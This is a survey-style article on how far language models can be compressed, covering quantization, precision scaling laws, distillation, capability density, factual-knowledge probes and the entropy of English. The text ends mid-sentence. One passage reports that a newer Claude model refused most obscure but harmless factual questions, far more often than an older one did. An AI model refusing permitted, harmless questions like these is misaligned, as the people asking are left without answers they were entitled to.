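Without fine-tuning, WaterSIC adds 0.02 bits of loss per token at 4 bits per weight, 0.12 at 3 bits, 0.73 at 2 bits and 3.1 at 1 bit. Each bit removed multiplies the extra loss by four to six, which is close to the fourfold rule for a single layer. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, was less affected by rounding. With fine-tuning, its perplexity rose from the original 9.73 to 10.18 at 2.125 bits, did not rise at 3.125 bits, and fell to 9.67 at 4.125 bits, so the fine-tuning probably did more than offset the rounding error.

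The formulas for high precision become unreliable between 0.5 and 2 bits per weight. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy list several effects that become important in this range. A method has to decide which combinations of inputs to drop, and shrink the rounded weights towards zero to compensate for the size of the rounding errors. It can also benefit from exploiting any pattern in the weights that the bell curve leaves out. Theory still gives the limit for bell-curve weights in this range, and a code built from random entries would come within 0.11 bits of it, but nobody has a practical way to search such a code for the best match.

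Speed is another obstacle. According to Ordentlich and Polyanskiy, unpacking an entropy code on a modern graphics chip takes about ten times as long as loading the uncompressed weights. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that good engineering can overcome much of this slowdown, at least when memory limits the number of requests. Lifar and colleagues did not measure the speed of their compressed models.

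### Training with rounded weights

All these limits apply to copies of an existing network. A different network with coarser weights might have the same abilities, and quantization-aware training tries to find one. During training, the network computes with rounded weights, while the training program keeps a precise version of each weight and applies its small adjustments to that version. Training can then settle on weights that still work after rounding.

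*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar and colleagues, 2024) treats low precision as a loss of parameters. A standard scaling law predicts a model's loss as

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Kumar and colleagues replaced N with an effective parameter count, which Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, give as

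N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3.

P is the number of bits and γ is another fitted constant. At high precision the bracket is close to 1, so every parameter counts in full. The cube reflects rounding in three places: the weights, the intermediate results that pass between layers, and the KV cache. With a fixed budget, using fewer bits per parameter allows more parameters, but each one counts for less. Because of the cube, the effective count drops very quickly when P is small, and the best precision is somewhere in the middle. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) puts the optimum that Kumar and colleagues found at around 6 bits.

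Kumar and colleagues also studied models that developers train at full precision and round afterwards. The extra loss from rounding follows

C × D^a × N^(−b) × e^(−P/c),

where C, a, b and c are again fitted constants. Larger models suffer less, but models trained on more tokens suffer more. The benefit of extra training data, B/D^β, gets smaller and smaller as D grows, while the penalty keeps growing. Beyond some point, more training therefore makes the rounded model worse even though the original continues to improve. A plausible reason is that longer training makes use of more of each weight's precision, so rounding destroys more that matters. This is a problem for small models in particular, because developers often train them on thousands of tokens per parameter.

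Later work mostly found lower optimums. With QuEST, a 2025 method for training with rounded weights, the best precision was about 4 bits. Lifar and colleagues cite two other studies, one that put it slightly above 3 bits and one that put it below 2. The optimum keeps changing as methods improve, which suggests that the 6-bit figure reflected the methods of 2024 more than any limit of neural networks.

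### One bit per weight

Maskey and colleagues looked for the best precision using two improvements that Kumar and colleagues had not consistently used. They gave each block of 64 weights a shared 16-bit scale, which adds 0.25 bits per weight, and they chose the permitted values to fit the distribution of the weights instead of spacing them evenly. They trained models with 0.8 billion, 1.4 billion and 3.9 billion parameters on 8 billion to 50 billion tokens, at six precisions from 1.25 to 8.25 bits.

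These experiments rounded only the weights, so the formula for the effective parameter count has a single factor, N × (1 − e^(−P/3.32)). The table applies it to the three precisions that Maskey and colleagues later compared in larger models.

| Bits per weight | Effective parameters per parameter | Effective parameters per bit of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| 4.25 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

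With a single factor, the effective parameter count per bit of memory always rises as precision falls. It never exceeds 1/3.32, or 0.30, and is already 0.25 at 1.25 bits. If the formula holds, developers with limited memory should use the lowest precision at which training is stable and use the memory saved for more parameters.

To test this, Maskey and colleagues trained three models that each take up about 7.8 gigabytes of memory. One has 4 billion 16-bit weights, another has 12 billion 4-bit weights, and the third has 31 billion 1-bit weights. The scores are percentages.

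| Test | 4 billion, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 9.9 | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 41.2 | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |

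The 1-bit model did best on nine of the twelve tests in the full comparison, and the 4-bit model did best on the other three. Most of the improvement came from going from 16 bits to 4, while going from 4 to 1 brought small gains and a few small losses.

The "1-bit" model also uses more than 1 bit per parameter on average. The tables that turn tokens into numbers and back stayed at 16 bits, and 7.8 gigabytes divided among 31 billion parameters is about 2 bits each. The comparison holds memory constant but not computation. All three models were trained with the same recipe on the same 150 billion tokens, so the 31-billion-parameter model took nearly eight times as much computation to train as the smallest. It still received only about 5 tokens per parameter, far fewer than most models of its size, so the result doesn't show how well 1-bit weights would work in a heavily trained model.

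### Errors that a larger model does not remove

Kim and colleagues argue that coarse weights do some damage at any network size, whereas an effective parameter count implies that adding weights can always make up for it. Their example is a network with a single weight. Its ideal value is 0.25, but the network can only use whole numbers, so the best available value is 0. Training adjusts a precise copy of the weight, and the network uses the copy's rounded value. The copy starts at 0.5, which rounds to 1. That is too high, so training lowers the copy in one step, and it now rounds to 0. Because 0 is slightly too low, training then raises the copy in three smaller steps back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. The network therefore uses 1 instead of 0 a quarter of the time, even with smaller steps or longer training.

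Kim and colleagues therefore added two constants to the scaling law. One represents lasting errors from rounding in the forward pass, which computes the network's output, and the other represents those from the backward pass, which determines how to adjust the weights. They tested the law on 375 training runs with 280 million to 910 million parameters and up to 35.8 billion tokens, using 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats in both passes. They also used 84 published runs with smaller models. For runs larger than those used to fit the law, its predictions had a squared error 1.6 to 11 times lower than those of an earlier law without the constants.

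For a model with 430 million parameters, the best 4-bit recipe increased the loss by 1.1% over 16-bit training. As training compute grows, the other avoidable parts of the loss shrink, so a constant penalty matters relatively more and the best precision for training rises. Assuming 4-bit arithmetic is 3 times as fast as 16-bit and 8-bit is 1.8 times as fast, Kim and colleagues calculate that developers should switch the forward pass from 4 bits to 8 at about 10^20 FLOP and the backward pass at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

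Their largest runs used roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the second figure is an extrapolation by a factor of 250. The calculation also concerns efficient training, with intermediate results rounded as well as weights, so it does not directly contradict the case for 1-bit weights in a finished model. But the formula of Maskey and colleagues has no term for error that remains however many parameters a model has, and they fitted it to models with at most 3.9 billion parameters. If 1-bit weights cause such an error, large 1-bit models will do worse than the formula predicts.

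### What a 1-bit model has to lose

The counting argument sets a limit that no training method can avoid. If a model with 27 billion parameters stores about 2 bits of facts per parameter, the most that Allen-Zhu and Li's networks could hold, it stores 54 billion bits. A 1-bit format uses one bit for each weight and a 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, or 1.125 bits per weight. That leaves about 30 billion bits for the whole model, so at least 44% of the stored information must be lost.

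Ternary weights, which can be -1, 0 or 1, take log2(3), or about 1.58, bits each. The same scales bring the total to 1.71 bits per weight, or 46 billion bits for the whole model. That is still too few, though the minimum loss is only 14%. Both minimums assume that the network uses every bit perfectly, and Allen-Zhu and Li's result for 4-bit weights suggests that real networks are unlikely to come close.

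The argument applies only if the original model is full. If it saw each fact only about 100 times in training, it might hold 27 billion bits, which could in principle fit into the 1-bit version. Nobody knows how full commercial models are, and they also need some of their capacity for language and reasoning.

The bound does not determine which facts a compressed model loses, or whether it instead becomes less certain about all of them. Common benchmarks might not reveal the loss, because many are multiple-choice or test skills such as arithmetic and programming. A better test would be to ask both the original and the compressed model for obscure facts without offering any options. Maskey and colleagues' 1-bit model did well on tests of knowledge, but it had nearly eight times as many parameters as the 16-bit model it was compared with. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how much a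 model with a fixed number of parameters would forget.

### A factor of sixteen, once

Going from 16 bits per weight to 1 reduces the memory the weights need by a factor of 16, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Developers can make this saving only once. An average below 1 bit is possible if most weights are zero, but that is in effect a network with fewer weights. If 90% are zero, it takes 0.47 bits per weight to record which ones are zero and another 0.1 bits for the signs of the rest, or 0.57 bits in total.

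The gain in speed is usually smaller than the gain in memory. To produce a token, the chip reads all the weights from memory, and with a single user this takes most of the time. In a test of one multiplication step, Maskey and colleagues measured a speed-up of 3.7 times with 4.25-bit weights and 7.6 times with 1.25-bit weights. When the chip processes many requests together, it reads each weight once for all of them and spends most of its time on arithmetic, which these formats do not reduce, and at 256 requests at once the speed-up had disappeared.

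A 1-bit network is also less capable than a 16-bit network with the same number of parameters. According to the formula of Maskey and colleagues, it needs about 3.2 times as many parameters to match the 16-bit network, so the memory needed for a given ability falls by a factor of only 4, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Some leading developers already use 4-bit weights, and the same formula implies that going down to 1 bit would reduce their memory needs by a further factor of about 1.5.

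## How small a model can be for a given ability

Developers can shrink a model by using fewer weights, as well as by storing each weight in fewer bits. They can cut parts out of a large network, or train a small network with the help of a large one. A smaller network needs less memory and less arithmetic per token. How small it can be depends on which abilities it has to keep.

### Pruning and distillation

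Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least to its output. The simplest method sets the smallest weights to zero. More careful methods estimate how much the loss would rise without each weight. Most chips still spend time multiplying by scattered zeros, so developers often remove whole rows of weights or layers, which leaves a smaller network that runs faster. Pruning usually damages the network, but further training repairs part of the damage.

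Distillation trains a small network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Suppose the training text contains "She poured the tea into the cup". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "cup" came next. In distillation, the teacher might give "cup" a probability of 60%, "mug" 20% and "sink" 2%, and the student learns to match all of these probabilities. At each position in the text, training lowers the sum of −p × log(q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. The sum is smallest when p and q are equal for every token.

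Developers can combine pruning and distillation. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) describes experiments in which the student is a pruned copy of the teacher, so it starts with some of the teacher's weights, and then learns from the original teacher through distillation.

### When a teacher helps

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They found that the student's loss follows

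L_S = L_T + G × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. G measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it rises as the teacher gets better. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%.

A better teacher lowers L_T but raises G. Beyond a certain point, the rise in G outweighs the fall in L_T and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap. Only the teacher's loss mattered in these experiments, so a small teacher trained for longer was as good as a large one trained briefly if both reached the same loss. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* had proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues treat such a rule as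 a special case that holds when every teacher balances size and training data most efficiently.

A biased coin shows why a teacher helps a student that has little data but not one that has plenty. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the teacher estimates 88%, an error of 2 percentage points. A student that sees ten flips will typically be off by about 9 points, so it does better by copying the teacher. After 10,000 flips its typical error is 0.3 points, and copying the teacher would make it worse. Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. Students with a teacher did better when training data was limited, but students trained without one caught up or overtook them once there was enough data. Larger students needed more data before this happened.

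The teacher also requires computation. Processing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes three times as much. Training a student with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Running a teacher with 10 billion parameters over the same text adds 2 × 10^21, and training that teacher on 200 billion tokens adds another 1.2 × 10^22. The total is 24 times the computation needed to train the student alone, enough to train it on 2.4 trillion tokens without a teacher.

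According to the scaling law, ordinary training always gives a better result than distillation for the same computation if the developer has to train the teacher and uses it for only one student. Distillation can be worthwhile if the teacher already exists, or if the developer wants to sell access to it or use it for many students. This fits the practice of large developers, who train a flagship model anyway and then distil smaller ones from it.

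Distillation therefore does not seem to lower the minimum model size for a given loss. It gets a student model closer to the best loss its size allows, with less data. However, Busbridge and colleagues measured loss on web text, and a teacher might be more useful for skills such as mathematics, where ordinary text contains few complete examples of the reasoning.

### The Densing Law

Small models have nevertheless improved very quickly. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures this improvement using capability density, the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's test scores, divided by the number the model has. If a model with 4 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3.

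To estimate how many parameters the reference model would need, Xiao and colleagues trained six small models with 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted a scaling law to their loss on the correct answers to test questions, including the reasoning steps. The small models were too weak to get useful test scores, so Xiao and colleagues used a separate group of better-trained models to relate loss to scores. They could then find the loss corresponding to any score and calculate how large a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to be to reach that loss.

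Xiao and colleagues applied this method to 29 open base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The five tests covered general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. A line through the densest models at each date rose by 0.73% a day, which means density doubled every 95 days. Xiao and colleagues give the doubling time as about 3.3 months because they rounded slightly differently. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the journal version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

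Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to more and better training data. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Because the reference models are always trained on 1 trillion tokens, a model can reach a higher density by training for longer. Part of the gain in density therefore comes from using more training computation in place of parameters. This is useful to anyone who runs the model often, but it has a limit, because in the scaling law for the reference models, extra data removes only the loss that comes from too little data and not the loss that comes from too few parameters.

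The density figures also depend on a long extrapolation, because the calculation assumes a trillion training tokens and the largest reference model trained on at most 50 billion. Some models' training data may also have included test questions, which would raise their apparent density. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not correct for it.

Pruning and distillation contributed less to the trend than one might expect. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger models they were made from. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original, while Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, a 4-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and Gemma-2-2B were less dense. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the small models had too little training after compression. This result is compatible with the benefits Busbridge and colleagues found, because a distilled model can be less dense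 than the larger model and still be better than a model of its own size trained without a teacher.

*Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) proposes a different measure of efficiency, which compares how well a model compresses text with the logarithm of the computation it uses per token. Across 52 open models, those in the same series scored nearly the same regardless of size, partly because the measure includes a constant chosen to produce this result. Scores differed between series because of differences in training data, the use of mixture-of-experts designs, and the number of tokens into which each model splits a text. Capability density leaves out this last factor, although splitting a text into fewer tokens reduces the computation needed to process it.

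### Why the trend has to end

If density doubles every 3.5 months, it increases about a thousandfold in just under three years, after ten doublings. A model with 1 billion parameters would then match a model with 1 trillion today. Ten more doublings would cut that to about a million parameters, and another twenty would cut it to about one.

A model with a million parameters could hold about 2 million bits of facts at the capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured. That is enough for the biographies of roughly 40,000 of their fictional people and nothing else. A trillion-parameter model can recall far more, so the trend must break down for factual knowledge well before the twentieth doubling. No comparable calculation exists for reasoning, because nobody knows the length of the shortest program that can reason well.

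Xiao and colleagues expect the trend to last for a considerable time, because the economic value of language models attracts investment in improving them. They report that density on one general-knowledge test grew 50% faster after the release of ChatGPT. Investment can help researchers find better methods sooner, but it can't raise the limit on how many bits a weight can store.

Models that run on laptops have improved a lot but are still large. Hugging Face reports in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* that the best model that runs on a MacBook Pro went from 10 to 47 points on a general index of ability in 24 months. The score doubled every 10.7 months, but we can infer little about density from this rate, because a doubled score can correspond to any change in the number of parameters. One of the listed models, Gemma 4 26B, takes up 14 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. It has 26 billion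 parameters, far more than the one billion that would be needed after three years of the Densing Law.

### Facts have not become cheaper to store

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, tests whether density has also grown for facts. It uses 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a little-known museum opened. Specifying a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. Other questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one work or institution connected with them.

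The questions fall into seven tiers of 200 each, from well known to very obscure. Li assigned them using six "landmark" models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier contains questions that no landmark answered correctly. A model's score is its average accuracy across the seven tiers.

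Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that such models store facts in nearly all their parameters.

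Li then added the release date to the analysis, using 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026. In this group, a model twice the size scored about 4.5 points higher on a 100-point scale. If density for facts doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size should rise by 1.29 points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

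This rules out the Densing Law's rate for these questions, but not slower progress. A gain of 0.33 points a month, the top of the interval, would double density for facts every 14 months. The Densing Law also describes the densest models at each date, while Li's regression describes the average model, so a few developers could have found a better way to store facts without changing the average much.

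Li compared the result with scores developers had published on other tests. The table shows how much these scores rose each month among models of the same size.

| Test | Open models compared | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | 93 | 0.09 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |

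Performance improved faster on tests that require more reasoning and hardly improved on SimpleQA, the other purely factual test. The SimpleQA result comes from only ten models, so it isn't strong evidence, but it is consistent with the result from the larger test.

### How reliable the test is

Li is the study's only author, and a coding agent planned the work, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the paper under his direction. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis of an earlier version. They found that 9.4% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong, often because several people or places shared a name, and that the code raised negative tier scores to zero although the paper said it did not. Fixing both problems lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from almost 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that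 he had made the paper in about four days and had known it was premature.

The flat trend over time held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the regression with adjustments for developer and model family, without the reasoning versions of models, without the open landmark models, and with both scoring methods. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero in every case. The current edition removes 89 ambiguous questions and no longer penalises wrong answers.

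The test counts a refusal as ignorance, although a model may know the answer and decline to give it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, below the 72.6% of the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model. If open models have also become more cautious, the test could miss an improvement in how they store facts.

The method is partly circular because the landmark models that define the tiers also help to calibrate the scores. Li also dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller landmark model answered them correctly and a larger one did not. Some of those questions were probably ambiguous, but dropping them makes size and score look more closely related than they are. Only two models in the calibration have about a trillion parameters or more, which is a serious problem for estimating the size of the largest closed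 models but matters less for the trend over time, which depends on all 100 models.

Even a perfectly flat trend would not prove that models have reached a limit on storage, because they could all be well below their capacity by about the same amount. Whether a model knows a fact depends heavily on how often its training text mentions it. For entities with many Wikipedia editions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time, presumably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. Developers may also have little reason to train models on obscure facts. The flat trend is an observed pattern, and only the counting argument puts a firm limit on storage.

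### Skill that rests on knowledge

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* explains the difference between the tests by dividing a model's parameters into three groups, which store facts, handle language, and carry out procedures such as reasoning and following instructions. Better training reduces the number of parameters needed for language and procedures, but not the number needed for facts. On this view, the Densing Law holds for skill but not for knowledge.

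The clearest examples support this division, since a short program can do addition but can't reproduce a list of random birth dates. Reasoning also seems to add little knowledge. Li compared 30 models with and without extra reasoning before the answer and found an average gain of 2.3 points. The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure ones, which suggests that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones.

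Most useful skills are harder to classify because they combine reasoning with knowledge of facts. A doctor diagnoses by reasoning from thousands of facts about diseases, and a programmer has to know what the functions in a library do. Even a language is partly a long list of arbitrary facts. If a translator knows 50,000 words, and each could correspond to any of 50,000 words in the other language, the dictionary contains about 780,000 bits. Storing it at 2 bits per parameter would take 390,000 parameters, which is negligible in a model with a billion parameters but a large share of a model with a million.

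The effect of reasoning on recall varies a lot. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points from reasoning, more than it would gain from a tenfold increase in size. A score on a factual test therefore depends partly on how well a model retrieves facts, not only on how many its parameters store.

Rising scores on reasoning tests may not show that models need fewer parameters for the same ability. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning, so they may do better by using more computation per answer. Developers' published scores on tests such as GPQA Diamond don't separate this effect from greater ability per parameter. Xiao and colleagues reduced this problem by testing base models with standard prompts, and suggest that future measures of density should count computation instead of parameters.

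The split between facts and reasoning is therefore a useful approximation. It is a good reason to expect slower progress in storing facts than in reasoning, but it doesn't determine the size of the smallest model that can do a particular job. For most jobs, that size depends on how many facts the model needs to have in memory while it works.

### A small core that looks things up

If facts take up most of a model, developers could leave them out and train a small reasoning core that looks facts up as needed. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, have favoured such models. The lookup method is called retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and the model reads them before answering.

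Retrieval works well for facts that models rarely see in training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites 2023 research by Mallen and colleagues, in which models were unreliable on less popular facts but succeeded when they could look them up. Weights also store these facts least efficiently. A collection of documents is easier to correct, too, because an editor can change one entry without retraining the model.

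Moving facts out of a model's weights and into documents it can search may not reduce the total number of bits. The full text of Wikipedia and English textbooks would take up about 40 gigabytes compressed with gzip and roughly 8.5 gigabytes compressed with the best language models, which is still more than the 7 gigabytes of 8-bit weights that might hold its facts. The saving comes from where the bits are stored, because a chip has to read all the weights of an ordinary dense model for each token it produces, while the documents can stay on a cheap disk until a search retrieves a few pages.

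Retrieval also adds computation, because the model has to read the retrieved text. A model with 1 billion parameters that reads 5,000 tokens of search results does about as much arithmetic as a model with 100 billion parameters that writes a 50-token answer without retrieval. The small model still needs much less memory, but for a simple question it may not be cheaper to run.

A more basic difficulty is that the model must already contain enough knowledge to search for the right thing. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can search for the patient's symptoms but may not realise which one matters most. A mathematician might not search for a theorem because nothing in the problem suggests it exists. Facts in memory can come to mind without a search, and much of expertise consists of noticing how they connect to the problem at hand.

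Errors also add up when a problem requires several facts. If each search finds the right fact 95% of the time, and the searches succeed or fail independently, a model that needs ten facts will find all of them only about 60% of the time. The model can check its results and search again, but that takes more computation and enough knowledge to recognise a mistake.

A small core would therefore need a broad outline of most subjects, the vocabulary to search them, and enough knowledge to judge which sources are reliable. It could leave out most dates, names and figures. The core could plausibly be much smaller than current models for many tasks, but nobody knows how much knowledge the outline must contain. Open-ended research probably requires a larger outline than answering customers' questions.

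### Measuring how much of a network is redundant

Another approach is to measure how much information a trained network uses. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) does this with the local learning coefficient, a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. The coefficient describes how precise a network's weights must be to keep its loss low.

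Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss exceeds the minimum by w². To keep the excess below a tolerance ε, the weight must lie between −√ε and √ε. If the tolerance becomes 100 times stricter, this range shrinks by a factor of 10. With two weights and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂², the permitted area shrinks by a factor of 100. But if the second weight has no effect on the loss, the area shrinks by a factor of only 10, the same as with one weight.

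In general, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1/2 for the network with one weight, 1 for the network with two weights that both matter, and 1/2 again when one of the two is redundant. A weight can also be partly redundant. If the excess loss is w⁴, the curve is so flat near its lowest point that λ is only 1/4.

The coefficient λ is related to description length because a sender can transmit any setting of the weights in the good region, rather than the exact one. If that region takes up a thousandth of all possible settings, about 10 bits are enough to identify it. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some code can describe a sufficiently accurate model and n pieces of data with about λ × log2(n) bits more than the entropy of the data, apart from terms that grow more slowly. For a trillion pieces of data, each unit of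 λ adds about 40 bits. If every parameter mattered fully, λ would be half the number of parameters, and the model would take about 20 bits per parameter. If λ were a tenth of that, the model would take about 2 bits per parameter.

The theorem assumes that the pieces of data are independent and that some setting of the network matches their true distribution exactly, neither of which is true of language. It also holds only for very large amounts of data, and the terms it leaves out could be significant for a real model.

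Urdshals and colleagues therefore compared estimates of λ with how far they could compress the Pythia models, a family of open language models for research. They took models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, saved at many points during training, and compressed them using methods that included rounding the weights and replacing large tables of weights with products of smaller ones. Models with a larger estimated λ were harder to compress. For rounding, the relationship was linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so these results support the estimates but don't prove them correct.

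Developers could use the method to estimate how much redundancy a particular network still has and judge when further rounding or pruning is likely to fail. It does not give a minimum size for an ability, because the theorem shows that a description of a certain length exists but does not rule out a shorter one. The coefficient is also local, meaning it describes only the region around one set of trained weights. An inefficient network might have a high λ and be hard to compress even if a short program could do the same job.

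## How much a body of text can teach

A model's size limits how many facts it can hold, and its training text limits how many it can learn. Estimates of what a text can teach usually start from the standard scaling law for a model's loss,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where the second term is the loss from having too few parameters (N) and the third is the loss from having too few training tokens (D). Suppose a model trained on a trillion tokens has an E of 1.7 nats per token and a value of 0.2 for each of the other terms, so that its loss is 2.1. If α and β are both 0.3, ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens halve both terms, and the loss falls to 1.9. Another tenfold increase in both brings it to 1.8, but no increase brings it below 1.7.

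E represents the entropy of the text itself, which no model can remove. A model can get its loss below E on its training text by memorising it, but its average loss on text it has not seen cannot fall below E.

Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it by fitting the formula to training runs of different sizes and calculating the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The true entropy of the text could be lower than this estimate, because a better kind of model might find patterns that all the models in those runs missed.

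### From guessing games to language models

Shannon estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess a text one letter at a time and counting how many guesses each letter took. An identical twin who made the same guesses could recover the text from these numbers, so the text cannot contain more information than the numbers do. If someone needs one guess for 80% of letters, two for 10% and three for 10%, the numbers carry 0.92 bits per letter. When people could see the previous 100 letters, Shannon's bounds on the entropy were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

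The number of guesses shows which letter a person expected but not how strongly. Later researchers got tighter bounds by asking people to bet on the next letter. A language model's loss on new text gives an upper bound directly.

In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) played Shannon's game with four open models of about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. With 100 characters of context, the models' loss on web text was within Shannon's bounds. The loss kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context in the experiment, whereas Shannon believed that the entropy levelled off at around 100. Beyond 1,000 characters, the results for three of the four models agreed almost perfectly.

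Hilberg later argued from Shannon's data that the entropy per character falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of characters of context. At that rate, it would fall tenfold between 100 and 10,000 characters and eventually approach zero. Scheibner and colleagues found a much slower decline, but no sign that it levels off in web text. Poems were harder to predict, and their entropy did seem to level off. So E may not be a single number even for one kind of text, because a model that can read further back has a lower floor.

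Two other recent estimates are close to Shannon's. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a language model's loss as 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) counted which letters follow which sequences in books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and grouped sequences with similar continuations. This method, which uses no language model, gave 0.77 bits per character for the books and 0.74 for prose written by GPT-5.

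| Source of the estimate | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's guessing game | Printed English | 0.6–1.3 |
| *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* | English text | 0.9–1.2 |
| *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* | Books, letters and spaces only | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1, cited by Badger and Neligeorge | Mixed collection | 0.54–0.55 |

The last row is in bits per byte, which is comparable with the others because an English character usually takes one byte. The estimates cover different texts and treat capitals, digits and punctuation differently, so the lowest figure is not necessarily the most accurate. Badger and Neligeorge think that estimating the entropy accurately with ordinary language models currently takes too much computation to be feasible. The entropy of English is probably below 1 bit per character for long passages of ordinary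 prose, but nobody knows how far below.

### A floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

A model whose loss is close to E may still have important things to learn, because loss is an average over all tokens and a difficult piece of reasoning may affect only a few of them. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, about a murder mystery that eventually names the criminal. If the book has 100,000 tokens and eight equally plausible suspects, a model that can't solve the mystery needs 3 bits to encode the name, while one that has solved it needs almost none. Their average losses differ by only about 0.00003 bits per token, which is too little to notice.

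Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. A detective novelist, for example, may choose the murderer first and then invent the evidence, while a model predicting the text has to infer the murderer from the evidence. Finzi and colleagues showed this effect in a small experiment. A program produced sequences of 512 symbols from a set of eight, using a random table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. A neural network trained to predict the sequences could see part of the table but had to infer the rest from the sequence. It learned to do this and reached the best possible loss, although the program never had to infer anything. The writers' ability is therefore not a strict upper limit on what a model can learn by predicting their text.

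Some patterns also take longer to learn than others. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters, its loss with short contexts soon neared its final value, while its loss with long contexts fell much more slowly. The last small reductions in loss may therefore come from learning connections between distant parts of a text, which are often what matters in an argument or a proof.

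E also depends on the text. A list of lottery results has a high E, but a model learns almost nothing from it. A model learns to multiply from a list of multiplication problems with their answers, and once it can, the answers add nothing to the loss. A model's loss could be close to E for web text as a whole but far above E for mathematical proofs, which make up only a small part of the web.

### The fewest tokens that could fill a model

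For facts, by contrast, information theory sets a minimum amount of data. If two different lists of facts produce the same training text, no learner can tell which list is true. The text must therefore contain at least as many bits as the facts a model learns from it. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits of facts. If each token carries about 3 bits of information, learning them takes at least about 4.7 billion tokens.

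This calculation makes several assumptions:

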